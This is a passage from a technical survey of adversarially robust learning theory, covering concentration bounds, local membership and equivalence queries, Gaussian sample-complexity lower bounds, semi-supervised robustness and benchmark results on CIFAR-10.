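An error region of probability 10^(−6) expands to cover 99% of the space within a distance of Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(10^(−6)) ≈ 2.33 + 4.75 ≈ 7.1. This distance is the same in every dimension, but the length of a typical input in dimension n grows like √n. In dimension 10,000 a typical input has length 100, so the adversary needs to move it only about 7% of its length.

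By this argument, a learner with m = 5,000 examples has an error region of probability at least 10^(−6) almost half of the time, and an adversary with a budget of 7.1 can then cause errors on at least 99% of inputs. This budget grows very slowly with m. With a trillion examples, the lower bound on the error region falls to 5 × 10^(−15), but a budget of about 10.1 is still enough to cause errors on 99% of inputs.

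To get a formula for the sample size, note that Φ⁻¹(a) is never below −√(2 ln(1/a)). An adversary with budget r can therefore push the risk to 99% whenever r ≥ √(2 ln(200m)) + 2.33. A learner that avoids this needs more than

e^((r − 2.33)²/2) / 200

examples, for any r above 2.33. The required sample grows exponentially in the square of the budget.

### The general concentration bound

The same argument works for uniformly random points on a sphere or in a cube, and for strings of independent bits. To treat these together, Diochnos and colleagues scale distances so that a typical input has norm about n. They then consider spaces with the following property: for any set that contains at least half of the probability, all but a fraction

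k₁ × e^(−k₂b²/n)

of the probability lies within distance b of the set, where k₁ and k₂ are constants. Such spaces form what mathematicians call a normal Lévy family.

This property concerns large sets, but it also controls how small ones expand. Let E be an error region of probability a, and suppose that less than half of the probability lies within distance b₁ of E. The inputs farther away then form a set with more than half of the probability, and every point of E is more than b₁ away from that set. The property then implies that a is at most k₁ × e^(−k₂b₁²/n). If b₁ is slightly larger than √(n ln(k₁/a)/k₂), a exceeds this bound, so at least half of the probability must lie within b₁ of E. A further move of √(n ln(k₁/β)/k₂) reaches all but a fraction β of the inputs.

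When a is of order 1/m and β is fixed, the total distance is at most a constant times √(n ln m). A learner can be robust to a budget b only if b is smaller than this, and solving for m gives

m ≥ 2^(Ω(b²/n)),

where Ω(b²/n) means at least some constant multiple of b²/n. In the Gaussian case, scaling multiplies every distance by about √n, so b²/n is just r² in the original units, which agrees with the formula above. A budget of √n × log n already requires more than any polynomial number of examples. As the budget approaches a fixed fraction of the norm, the bound approaches exponential growth in n, against linear growth for ordinary learning of halfspaces.

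The theorem rules out even a learner that only has to keep its risk below 0.9 with probability 0.51. For halfspaces, the learner fails on at least half of all targets. This is because choosing a boundary in a random direction and tilting it slightly in another random direction gives two targets, each equally likely to be any halfspace through the origin, and the learner fails on at least one target in every such pair.

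If the weights of a halfspace can be arbitrary real numbers, no finite sample is enough. Two targets whose boundaries pass through the origin at a tiny angle to each other disagree on a thin wedge between the boundaries. An adversary with budget r can push almost any input within distance r of the first boundary into that wedge, however thin. For r = 1, about 68% of Gaussian inputs are that close. For any sample size m, some angle is so small that the sample almost certainly misses the wedge, which leaves an average risk of at least about 0.34. Diochnos and colleagues note this kind of impossibility but consider it unrealistic, because computers store numbers with finite precision. With finite precision, there are only finitely many halfspaces, and a very large sample can identify the right one.

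More data also stops helping if the adversary can delete training examples. Suppose the adversary removes every example on which two close targets disagree, which may be as few as one in n^10. The learner's error region then never shrinks below that order of magnitude, and a perturbation of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, can move almost any input into it.

### The two bounds applied to conjunctions

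Both bounds cover monotone conjunctions on uniform bits, where b is the number of flips ρ. The conjunction of the first k − 1 bits and the conjunction of the first k bits disagree with probability 2^(−k), so they provide the close pairs required for the concentration argument. The concentration argument gives a bound of 2^(Ω(ρ²/n)), while the direct argument gives about 0.35 × 4^ρ.

As Gourdeau and colleagues point out, the concentration bound is trivial until ρ reaches about √n. With n = 10,000 and ten flips, ρ²/n is 0.01, which gives no useful bound, while the direct argument gives a lower bound of 363,000 examples. With 100 flips, ρ²/n is only 1, while the direct bound is about 6 × 10^59 examples.

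This gap exists because the concentration argument must allow for the error region that expands most slowly. The strings on which a 20-bit conjunction outputs 1 make up about one millionth of the space, and ten flips can reach them from more than half of all inputs. In 10,000 dimensions, the strings with unusually few ones can make up an equally small set, but the adversary needs about 238 flips to reach it from half of all inputs. The conjunction is easier to attack because the adversary knows which bits to change.

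Where concentration applies, it forces the risk close to 1, while the direct proof forces it only to about ⅛. Concentration also works for classes that contain no conjunctions. Diochnos and colleagues left open the exact budget at which the required sample size becomes super-polynomial. For conjunctions on uniform bits, the results above show that this budget is just beyond order log n, far below √n.

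### Measuring concentration in image data

How much the concentration bound matters in practice depends on how image data are distributed, since photographs are not Gaussian noise. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to estimate concentration from samples. Given an error rate a and a perturbation budget, they look for a set of probability at least a whose expansion by that budget covers as little of the data as possible. If the smallest expansion covers 20% of the data, no classifier with an ordinary error of a or more can be robustly correct on more than 80% of inputs. They call this limit the intrinsic robustness of the problem.

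The method searches only over simple sets, because searching all possible sets is infeasible and searching very complicated ones would overfit the sample. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, each candidate set is everything outside a union of T boxes. The estimate provably converges to the true value if T and the sample size grow together at suitable rates, but the practical search procedure may miss the best set.

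They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In most settings, the limit implied by concentration was far above the robustness of the best trained models. Concentration therefore could not be the only reason for the models' lack of robustness.

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with halfspaces, for which the distance from any image has a simple formula. Their estimates stabilized with about a tenth as much data, and they found sets that expand even less. For CIFAR-10, when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 of its full range, the estimated intrinsic robustness rose from about 82% to above 93%. They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the image data they tested.

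Their extension of the Gaussian formula suggests one reason real data may be less concentrated. When the coordinates are correlated, the formula divides the distance r by the largest standard deviation in any direction. Suppose a Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions still has a typical length of about 100, but has a standard deviation of 50 along one direction. The slowest-expanding region of probability 10^(−6) must then be expanded by a distance of about 354 to cover 99% of the probability, up from 7.1. Pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a few directions, such as overall brightness, account for much of the variation.

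The labels also suggest weak concentration at this scale. Boats make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If a change of 8/255 never turns a boat into anything else or anything else into a boat, then a classifier that mislabels every boat and nothing else has both an ordinary error and a robust risk of 10%. The perturbation does not expand its error region, so intrinsic robustness is at least 90% for any error rate up to 10%. So whenever each class has a substantial share of the data and perturbations preserve the true label, the data cannot be strongly concentrated at that budget. The concentration bound applies to larger budgets, which can move typical inputs across a class boundary.

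Whether such budgets deserve study is disputed. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody argue in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks* that they do, because the target still has an error-region risk of zero, whereas agnostic guarantees under corrupted-input risk can become vacuous. Their argument justifies the error-region definition, but does not show that anyone needs a photograph classifier to be right after changes large enough to turn a picture of a boat into a picture of a dog.

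High intrinsic robustness also does not guarantee that a learner can achieve it. The measurements show that some error region expands slowly, but a learner cannot choose where its errors fall, and Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that finding a classifier with that error region may be infeasible. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) tries to make the estimate more realistic by searching only among regions where human annotators tend to disagree about the labels or with the official ones, because classifiers are more likely to make mistakes on such images. Some of the most uncertain CIFAR-10 images turned out to be mislabelled. Narrowing the search can only lower the estimated limit. The estimates from the half of the test images used for the search also held on the other half.

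## What a learner gains by asking about inputs near its training examples

In the two-bit example, the learner could identify the target with one extra label, which no amount of training data would supply. It could take any training example, flip its first bit and ask for the target's label at the new string. If the label changes, the target is c₁, and otherwise it is c₂.

A membership query asks for the target's label at an input the learner chooses, which in the original model can be any input. When Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, their algorithm often asked about images that looked meaningless to the people labeling them. In 2013 Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade proposed a restricted version, the λ-local membership query, which asks for the target's label at a point within distance λ of some training example. These queries suit error-region risk, which depends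 on the target's labels near ordinary inputs. As Gourdeau and colleagues note, they don't help with corrupted-input risk, since the label of x is already the required answer on all of U(x).

A learner can identify any parity function on n bits with n local queries. It takes one example and flips each bit in turn, asking for the label each time. The label changes exactly when the flipped bit is relevant, so the method works for every distribution and every budget.

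### Why conjunctions stay hard

The same method works for conjunctions once the learner has an input labelled 1, because flipping a relevant bit then changes the label to 0. Under the uniform distribution, the difficulty is finding such an input, and Gourdeau proved that membership queries do not remove this difficulty. The proof uses conjunctions that may require some bits to be 1 and others to be 0.

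Fix two separate sets of 2ρ positions. Each set has 4^ρ possible conjunctions, one for every combination of values that its bits can take. Choose a conjunction at random from each set, c₁ and c₂, and let a coin flip decide which is the target. Any input has just one combination of values on each set, so a label of 0 rules out at most one candidate per set. After k labels, c₁ and c₂ both output 0 on everything the learner has looked at with probability at least

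1 − 2k/4^ρ.

When that happens, the learner outputs the same hypothesis whichever target is real. An adversary with ρ flips can separate the two conjunctions on at least 15/32 of inputs, so the triangle inequality gives

average risk ≥ (1 − 2k/4^ρ) × ½ × 15/32.

Gourdeau states the theorem for 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, which leave an average risk of at least 15/256, or about 0.06. The count allows many more labels than this. With ten flips, a learner that has seen 262,144 labels from examples and queries combined still has an average risk of at least 0.11.

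This argument does not depend on the radius λ, so the bound holds even if the learner can ask about any string. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help either, because those answers are nearly always 0. The budget at which conjunctions stop being learnable from polynomially many labels is therefore of order log n, as it was without queries.

The proof does not cover monotone conjunctions, because there is only one for each set of positions. If λ were n, the learner could start from the all-ones string, which satisfies every monotone conjunction, and find the target with n queries. It is an open question whether queries close to random examples can also avoid the exponential complexity.

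Membership queries also help little in testable learning, where the learner must check its assumptions about the distribution as well as learn. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) proves that any class that can be testably learned with queries in the agnostic setting can also be agnostically learned from random examples alone, in polynomially related time.

### Asking about a whole neighbourhood

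A singleton is a function that outputs 1 on exactly one string. Suppose every training example is the same 100-bit string, and the target is a singleton whose string differs from it in at most five bits. There are about 79 million candidates, and each membership query tests one of them. If the learner could instead propose the constant function 0 and ask for an input where it is wrong, it would identify the target after one question.

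In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues introduced the local equivalence query, which lets a learner ask about inputs near its training examples. The learner submits a training example x and a hypothesis h. An oracle, meaning whatever answers the query, either confirms that h matches the target at every point within distance λ of x or returns a point within that distance where they differ. If there are several such points, it may return any of them. Dana Angluin's older equivalence query compares h with the target on the entire input space.

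In ordinary PAC learning, random examples can largely replace equivalence queries, because a hypothesis h that agrees with the target on many fresh examples probably has small error. Under error-region risk, a fresh example shows only whether h is correct at that point, and h may still be wrong elsewhere in the ball around it.

### The radius has to match the budget

Local equivalence queries make distribution-free learning possible when λ = ρ. For many classes it remains impossible when λ is even one bit smaller.

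The impossibility proof reuses a hard pair of targets from earlier, the conjunctions of the first ρ bits and of the first ρ + 1 bits, with the all-zero string as the only training input. Every string within distance λ < ρ of the all-zero string has fewer than ρ ones, so both targets output 0 on it. The oracle can therefore answer every query identically for both targets. But the adversary can flip the first ρ bits to reach an input on which the targets differ, so the average risk is at least ½ after any number of examples and queries.

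On bit strings, this works for any class with two functions that agree throughout some ball of radius λ but differ elsewhere. Suppose the ball's centre moves one bit at a time towards a point where the functions differ. Just before the ball first includes a disagreement, the nearest one is λ + 1 flips from the centre, which is within the adversary's reach. A distribution that always produces this centre defeats the learner. This doesn't work for parities because any two of them disagree within one flip of every string, so λ = 1 is enough for every adversary budget.

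When λ = ρ, the learner can use the oracle to check whether a training example counts towards the error-region risk of h. It can then keep correcting h until none of the training examples counts, which is RERM for error-region risk. Gourdeau and colleagues believe that their algorithms were the first to do this.

A hypothesis that passes on a large enough sample probably has low risk. If h has risk above ε, it passes on m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For a finite hypothesis class H, the probability that any such h passes is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

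m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The formula depends on neither the distribution nor the budget. There are about 3^n conjunctions of n bits, since each bit must be 1, must be 0 or does not matter. With n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, about 110,000 examples are enough. Without queries, a learner facing an adversary that can flip 100 bits would need more than 10^59 examples, even for uniformly random bits.

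For infinite classes, a VC dimension replaces ln |H|, and the bound gains a factor of log(1/ε). It is the VC dimension of a family of sets, one for each pair of functions in the class. Each set contains the inputs from which the adversary can reach a point where the two functions disagree. Gourdeau shows that this dimension is at most of order n³ for halfspaces in n dimensions with perturbations of limited Euclidean length. That bound is probably loose. For halfspaces on n-bit strings and a budget of n − 1 flips, the dimension is exactly 2. Large budgets can thus reduce the number of examples needed, but the learner must then learn more from queries. If the adversary can change every bit, one example is enough, and the learner must get the remaining information from the oracle's counterexamples.

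### Counting the queries

The number of queries the learner needs depends on how many counterexamples it can receive before its hypothesis is right. Online learning theory studies nearly the same quantity, the total number of mistakes a learner makes when inputs arrive one at a time and it must predict each label before seeing the correct one. The model assumes no distribution over the inputs, and an adversary may choose them.

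The best learner's worst-case number of mistakes equals the Littlestone dimension L of the class, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. The dimension is defined using complete binary trees with an input at each branching point and two branches below it, labeled 0 and 1. For each path down the tree, some function in the class must match the labels along it. L is the depth of the deepest such tree. An adversary can force L mistakes by walking down this tree and always declaring the learner's prediction wrong. Littlestone's algorithm never makes more than L mistakes, because it predicts whichever label would leave the remaining functions with the larger dimension, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

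L is at least the VC dimension d and at most log₂ of the number of functions. It can be far below this upper limit. For example, singletons have L = 1 no matter how many there are, because a deeper tree would require a function that outputs 1 on two different inputs.

Gourdeau showed that an online learner that makes at most M mistakes can be turned into a robust learner that uses on the order of m × M local equivalence queries, where m is the number of training examples. Each counterexample is a mistake by the online learner, so there are at most M of them. After each one, the hypothesis changes and examples that had passed may now fail, so the learner may have to check all m again.

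Conjunctions avoid the repeated checks. The learner starts with a hypothesis that requires every bit to be both 0 and 1, and therefore always outputs 0. At any counterexample the target outputs 1, so the learner deletes each requirement that the counterexample violates. It never deletes a requirement of the target. The new hypothesis outputs 1 wherever the old one did and possibly on more inputs, but only where the target also outputs 1. Wherever the old hypothesis matched the target, the new one still does. Each example has to pass only once, which gives at most

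m + 2n

queries. In the numerical example this is about 112,000, while m × L would be at least 110 million.

The dependence on n is unavoidable. Gourdeau also proved a lower bound that uses only trees whose inputs all lie within distance ρ of the root. If the deepest such tree has depth k, then for some distribution the expected number of queries is at least (k − 1)/2. For conjunctions and budgets of at least two flips, k is at least n.

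Counterexamples from a less hostile adversary may not help the learner much. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) studies queries about the whole input space, with a restricted type of adversary called symmetric. The expected number of queries is still at most of order L, and some symmetric adversaries force every learner to make that many.

A query radius larger than the adversary's budget can even be a disadvantage. Suppose the target is a dictator, the only training input is the all-zero string, and the adversary can flip one bit. With a query radius of λ = 1, the learner proposes the constant function 0, and the counterexample must contain a single 1, which identifies the target's bit. An oracle with unlimited radius can return strings with many ones, each of which eliminates only about half of the remaining candidates, so the learner needs about log₂ n queries, or ten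 for 1,024 bits.

### Real-valued inputs and the adversary's precision

For thresholds on the real line, L is infinite. Each counterexample narrows the interval that contains the true threshold, but the oracle can always pick another point inside it. Halfspaces include thresholds, and Gourdeau proved that for every positive budget some distribution makes the expected number of queries infinite.

The counterexamples can continue forever even when there is a gap between the two classes in the data. Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1, the target's threshold is 0, and ρ = 1.5. Both inputs are 1 away from the threshold, but the adversary can reach every point between −0.5 and 0.5 from either one, so the counterexamples can keep moving closer to 0. Gourdeau and colleagues claimed a finite bound for such cases in the first version of their paper and later published this example as a correction. The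 bound is finite if the gap also holds at every point the adversary can reach, but then perturbations never change the true label and the two definitions of risk are equivalent.

An alternative is to limit the adversary's precision. An adversary of precision τ may use a point z only if, throughout the ball of radius τ around z, the hypothesis gives one label and the target gives the other. The reason for this limit is that each new counterexample in the endless threshold game takes one more bit to write down. For thresholds between 0 and B, the limit reduces the maximum number of mistakes from infinity to log₂(B/τ) − 1, rounded down, which is 8 for B = 1 and τ = 0.001.

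Halfspaces cost far more. If perturbed inputs have length at most B, the perceptron, a classic algorithm that adjusts its boundary after each mistake, gives a bound of

m × B²/τ²

queries. With the same values of B and τ, that is a million queries per training example.

Limiting the adversary's precision also weakens the guarantee, because errors in thin regions no longer count. For parities, every ball of radius one bit flip contains both labels, so an adversary with that precision has no usable points and robust learning becomes ordinary learning.

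### Who could answer these queries

People can answer membership queries by labelling inputs, as internet users do when they caption images. Querying only inputs close to real examples should reduce the problem Baum and Lang encountered, though it could return if λ is large.

Local equivalence queries require much more from the oracle. One label is enough to verify a counterexample, but confirming that none exists requires knowing the target throughout the ball. For a string of 1,000 bits and ten flips, the ball contains more than 10^23 strings. Gourdeau proposes approximating the oracle with a simulated attacker that searches for points where the hypothesis and the target differ, and regards this as a form of adversarial training. The learner can use any counterexample the attacker finds. But a failed search does little to confirm that no counterexample exists, and the sample-size guarantee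 depends on that confirmation. If the attacker searches reliably only out to a smaller radius, the impossibility proof for λ < ρ applies.

Ordinary adversarial training needs no new labels. Its idealized form is the Perfect Attack Oracle from *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021). The oracle searches for a perturbation of x where the prediction of h differs from the label of x. It is therefore suited to corrupted-input risk, and it can return counterexamples where h agrees with the target.

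Labels are easiest to get when the target is a program. Researchers have used membership and equivalence queries to extract simple automata from recurrent neural networks, which can label any string the learner submits. Equivalence queries are still harder to answer than membership queries. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), which defines both kinds of query for formal languages (sets of strings), notes that finitely many membership labels generally do not identify the target language.

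## The extra data needed to separate two Gaussian classes robustly

Under corrupted-input risk, a learner does not need to ask about nearby inputs, but robust learning can still require far more examples than ordinary learning. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a problem in which one example is enough when there is no adversary.

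### One example is enough without an adversary

In their model, each input has n coordinates and a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs labelled +1 form a round Gaussian cloud centred at an unknown point θ, and those labelled −1 form an identical cloud centred at −θ. In symbols,

x = yθ + σg,

where σ is the noise level and g has independent standard normal coordinates. The length of θ is about √n, so its typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise level σ is a small constant times n^(1/4). The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ρ.

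Take n = 100 million and σ = 50. A single coordinate is nearly useless for predicting the label, because the noise is about 50 times as large as the signal. But weak evidence from 100 million coordinates adds up. Given one training example (x, y), the learner computes w = yx and labels a new input x′ by the sign of the score

w·x′ = w₁x′₁ + … + wₙx′ₙ.

For a new input labelled +1, the average score is about n, because both w and x′ contain θ. The score's standard deviation is about σ²√n, which is n/4 here. The classifier makes a mistake only if the score falls at least four standard deviations below its average, so the ordinary error is about 0.003%.

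An adversary does the most damage by moving each coordinate by ρ against the sign of the corresponding weight. This lowers the score by ρ × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 40, so with ρ = 0.5 the score falls by about 20n from a starting value of only about n. The classifier is then wrong on practically every input, even though the perturbation in each coordinate is a hundredth of the noise.

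The classifier w = θ is robust. The same attack lowers its score by only about 0.4n, and the remaining 0.6n is 120 times the standard deviation of the noise. The learner can approach θ by averaging yx over many examples, and here about 500 examples bring the robust error down to 1%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, when ρ is at most ¼ and σ is small enough, this average is robust once the sample size m is of order ρ²√n.

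### Erasing what the sample revealed

No other learner can do much better. Suppose the coordinates of θ are independent standard normal variables. Then every learner has an expected robust error of at least ½ × (1 − 1/n) if

m ≤ ρ²σ² / (8 ln n),

which is a constant times ρ²√n/log n. A classifier that ignores its input has a robust error of ½, so a learner with this few examples gains almost nothing from them.

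The proof starts from what the sample reveals about θ. Each training example gives yx, which is θ plus noise. Let z̄ be the average of these m vectors. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of θ given the sample is a Gaussian centred at

μ = z̄ × m/(σ² + m).

Given only the sample, a fresh input labelled +1 follows a distribution centred at μ, and one labelled −1 follows a distribution of the same shape centred at −μ. The adversary subtracts μ from every input labelled +1 and adds μ to every input labelled −1. Both distributions are now centred at the origin, so the perturbed input carries no information about its label, and any classifier learned from the sample is wrong half of the time.

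The adversary can do this only if no coordinate of μ exceeds ρ in absolute value. Over the random draw of θ and the sample, each coordinate of μ is normal with mean 0 and variance m/(σ² + m). The largest of the n coordinates is rarely more than √(8 ln n) standard deviations from 0, and the condition on m keeps that distance below ρ. In the numerical example, the simplified condition covers only 4 training examples, but calculating the probability directly shows that the robust error is still at least 49.5% after 15.

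The two-point argument used a pair of targets that no learner could tell apart using the data. Here the data contain some information about the target, but so little that the adversary can cancel it.

This adversary needs to know the training sample and the label of each test input, but not the classifier. It moves all inputs of a class in the same way. As Schmidt and colleagues note, the bound therefore also holds without an adversary if the centres of the two classes in the test data have shifted by up to ρ in each coordinate. The worst shift depends on the training sample but not on the learner.

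They also asked whether order n examples are still enough to learn halfspaces on every distribution with an adversary. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that they are, which is consistent with the smaller √n bound.

The bound is an average over all possible centres, so a learner with prior knowledge of θ can succeed with less data. Real images may also have less noise than the model assumes.

### Rounding away the perturbation

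Schmidt and colleagues also built the Bernoulli model, in which ordinary learning is just as easy but robustness can require no extra data. Every coordinate of θ and of x is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of x equals the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability ½ + τ, where τ is a constant times n^(−1/4). With n = 100 million and τ = 0.01, each coordinate of x matches that of yθ 51% of the time. A classifier trained on one example again has an ordinary error of about 0.003%.

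Linear classifiers are fragile here too. Even with w = θ, the average score is 2τn and the adversary can lower it by ρn, so the classifier fails once ρ exceeds 2τ, or 0.02. When ρ is of the same order as τ, a learner limited to linear classifiers needs at least about √n examples, up to a logarithmic factor. When ρ exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, regardless of sample size.

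Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1, a nonlinear step, solves the problem when ρ is below 1. The adversary then cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so rounding recovers the original input. A linear classifier learned from one example and applied after rounding therefore has a robust error equal to its ordinary error. It tolerates perturbation budgets almost fifty times the limit for linear classifiers without rounding.

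Most pixels in MNIST are close to black or white, so the dataset resembles the Bernoulli model. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to networks trained on MNIST, the networks needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. In the Gaussian model, no such layer can reduce the number of examples needed below the lower bound, because the bound applies to every classifier.

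### The exact cost of hiding part of the signal

The bounds for the Gaussian model left a gap between ρ²√n/log n and ρ²√n. The lower bound includes only the cases where the adversary can erase μ completely, but shrinking μ until it is small compared with the noise is nearly as damaging. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculated the effect of partial erasure exactly in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

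Optimal transport is the study of how to match one distribution with another while minimizing a quantity such as the average distance between matched points. Bhagoji and colleagues match as much of one class as possible with the other, pairing only inputs that the adversary can turn into the same point. As in the two-bit example, any classifier fails on at least one input of each pair. If the classes are equally likely and the matching covers a share M of each, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve is exactly M/2.

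For two Gaussian clouds, the best attack moves each coordinate of the centre towards 0 by ρ, or all the way to 0 if it is closer than that. The lowest possible robust error is Φ(−a), where

a = (1/σ) × √(sum over i of max(|θᵢ| − ρ, 0)²).

The same formula gives the lowest error any learner can achieve after m examples, with μ in place of θ and a tiny correction to σ for the remaining uncertainty. In the numerical example, the best learner needs about 63 examples for a robust error of one third, and about 112 for 1%. The plain average needed about 500. The best learner ignores every coordinate whose estimate is within ρ of 0, since the adversary can erase it. After 112 examples, it uses fewer than 2% of the coordinates. For large n, the necessary sample size is of order ρ²√n/log n, so the original lower bound was tight up to a constant factor, and plain averaging needs more examples than necessary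 by a logarithmic factor.

Bhagoji and colleagues also applied their matching theorem to images, using 2,000 from each of two classes. When they limited the change to each pixel, the classes were so well separated that the bound was uninformative. When they limited the Euclidean length of the change, the bound became informative at larger budgets, and trained networks fell further short of it as the budget grew. However, the method can miss overlap between the classes. Two random points from the same high-dimensional Gaussian are usually far apart, so a finite sample can look perfectly separable even if the underlying distributions are not.

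### Guarantees for every centre

The results so far average over random centres. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) study the worst case instead, for Gaussian classes of any shape and a wide range of perturbation sets, in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. They measure difficulty by the signal left after the best attack, r = 2a.

One of their examples shows why the ordinary signal is a poor guide to robust error. Let σ = 1 and let the adversary change each coordinate by up to 6/√n. Suppose θ is either 6 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, or 6/√n in every coordinate. Both vectors have length 6, so the lowest ordinary error is about one in a billion in either case. The adversary barely reduces the signal when it is concentrated in one coordinate, but erases it when it is spread across all of them, and then no classifier has a robust error below ½.

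For a fixed r, Dan and colleagues proved that the learner's robust error exceeds the best possible by about

e^(−r²/8) × n/m,

up to lower-order terms in r. This is also the rate for ordinary classification of two clouds with signal r. Their lower bound follows from that comparison, because any classifier that is robust on the original clouds must also do well on the clouds that the adversary has moved closer together.

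Robust learning therefore takes as much data as ordinary learning with a weaker signal. Suppose σ = 1, θ has length 3, and the adversary may move an input by a Euclidean distance ρ. To get equally close to the best achievable error, a robust learner needs roughly e^(3ρ − ρ²/2) times as many examples as an ordinary one. That is about 1.3 times as many for ρ = 0.1 and 12 times as many for ρ = 1. These rates apply to large samples, whereas the √n bound applies to a learner that has seen very few examples.

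More data do not always make up for a poorly chosen method. The plain average converges to the direction of θ, which is the best direction for ordinary error but not always for robust error. In simulations with 50 coordinates, the plain average's robust error levelled off above the optimum, while the estimator of Dan and colleagues, which first subtracts the best attack, kept improving.

### Whether labels or inputs are scarce

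In the Gaussian model, the extra examples do not need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) analyses self-training, in which the learner averages its few labelled examples to get a rough classifier, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then averages those inputs with their guessed labels. Wrong guesses weaken the signal in the average but hardly change its direction, and the noise shrinks as the sample grows.

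The labelled sample provably only has to be large enough for an ordinary error of one third. The number of unlabelled inputs must be of the same order as the number of labelled examples a fully supervised robust learner would need, although the constant in the guarantee is 72 times larger. In the numerical example, self-training is easy because one labelled example is enough to label 500 others, almost certainly without a mistake.

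Self-training needs more unlabelled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. If only half come from the two Gaussian classes and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs about four times as many inputs in total.

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, extended the separate treatment of labels and inputs to any hypothesis class and any distribution. The number of labels needed depends on VC_U, the largest number of points whose entire perturbation sets the class can label in every possible way. VC_U is at most the VC dimension d and can be much smaller. For halfspaces on inputs of length at most 1, with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1, it is at most about 100 in any dimension.

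In the realizable setting, their learner needs, up to logarithmic factors,

- (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples, and
- (d × d* + log(1/δ))/ε unlabelled ones, where d* is the dual VC dimension, the VC dimension with the roles of points and hypotheses swapped.

The learner first uses the labelled examples to find a classifier with a small ordinary error. To keep the number of labels low, it counts a hypothesis as wrong at x whenever the hypothesis gives more than one label within U(x). This classifier may not be robust, but it labels the unlabelled inputs well enough to train a supervised robust learner on them. The number of unlabelled inputs needed depends on that second learner, so a better one reduces it. In ordinary distribution-free learning, unlabelled data do not comparably reduce the number of labels needed.

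The saving is smaller in the agnostic setting. If the best hypothesis in the class has robust risk η, a learner with about VC_U/ε² labels can guarantee a risk of 3η + ε. With η = 10%, that is just over 30%. Attias and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, a learner with a number of labels proportional to VC_U cannot guarantee a risk of cη for any c below 3/2, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Reaching a risk of η + ε can take as many labels as the known lower bound for fully supervised learning.

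### Robust accuracy on photographs

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to produce a network that fit the 50,000 training images even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images, although its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with little difference between training and test. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

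In experiments, extra training images raised robust accuracy almost as much without labels as with them. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and raised robust accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5%, for changes of up to 8/255 of each pixel's range. On SVHN they started with 73,000 labelled images and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised it to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave on CIFAR-10. The learner must still train for robustness. When Carmon and colleagues used the extra images for ordinary self-training, robust accuracy was 0%.

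Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen above 70%. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 70.69% for a model from 2023, at the same budget of 8/255, and later models have scored a few points higher. Robustness still lowers ordinary accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 82% to 94% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 99.44% for the ordinary reference model.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with model size and the amount of synthetic training data. The trend flattens near 90%, partly because some attacks within the allowed perturbation size produce images that people also misclassify. Low-quality synthetic images limit the benefit of adding more.

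Larger language models seem to need less data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that they learn more from each adversarial example, although each round of training takes more compute. The choice of examples also matters, since in the same paper, classifiers of every size trained against a weak attack that inserts random tokens failed to reduce a stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target.

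The 2023 model with 70.69% robust accuracy was trained with extra images from a generator that had learned only from CIFAR-10's training set. A lower bound like the Gaussian one applies to everything a learner can compute from its sample, including synthetic images. The original 50,000 images therefore contained enough information for about 70% robust accuracy, and the 2018 gap arose at least partly because the training methods of the time failed to extract it. Whether a shortage of data causes the remaining errors is still unclear.

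## Why choosing the best hypothesis from the class can fail

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 for which no amount of data is enough if the learner must choose its output from the class, even though some hypothesis in it has zero corrupted-input risk (robust risk, for short). More data therefore does not always fix the kind of failure seen in the 2018 CIFAR-10 network, which fit its training images under attack but failed on perturbed test images.

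### Errors hidden near each input

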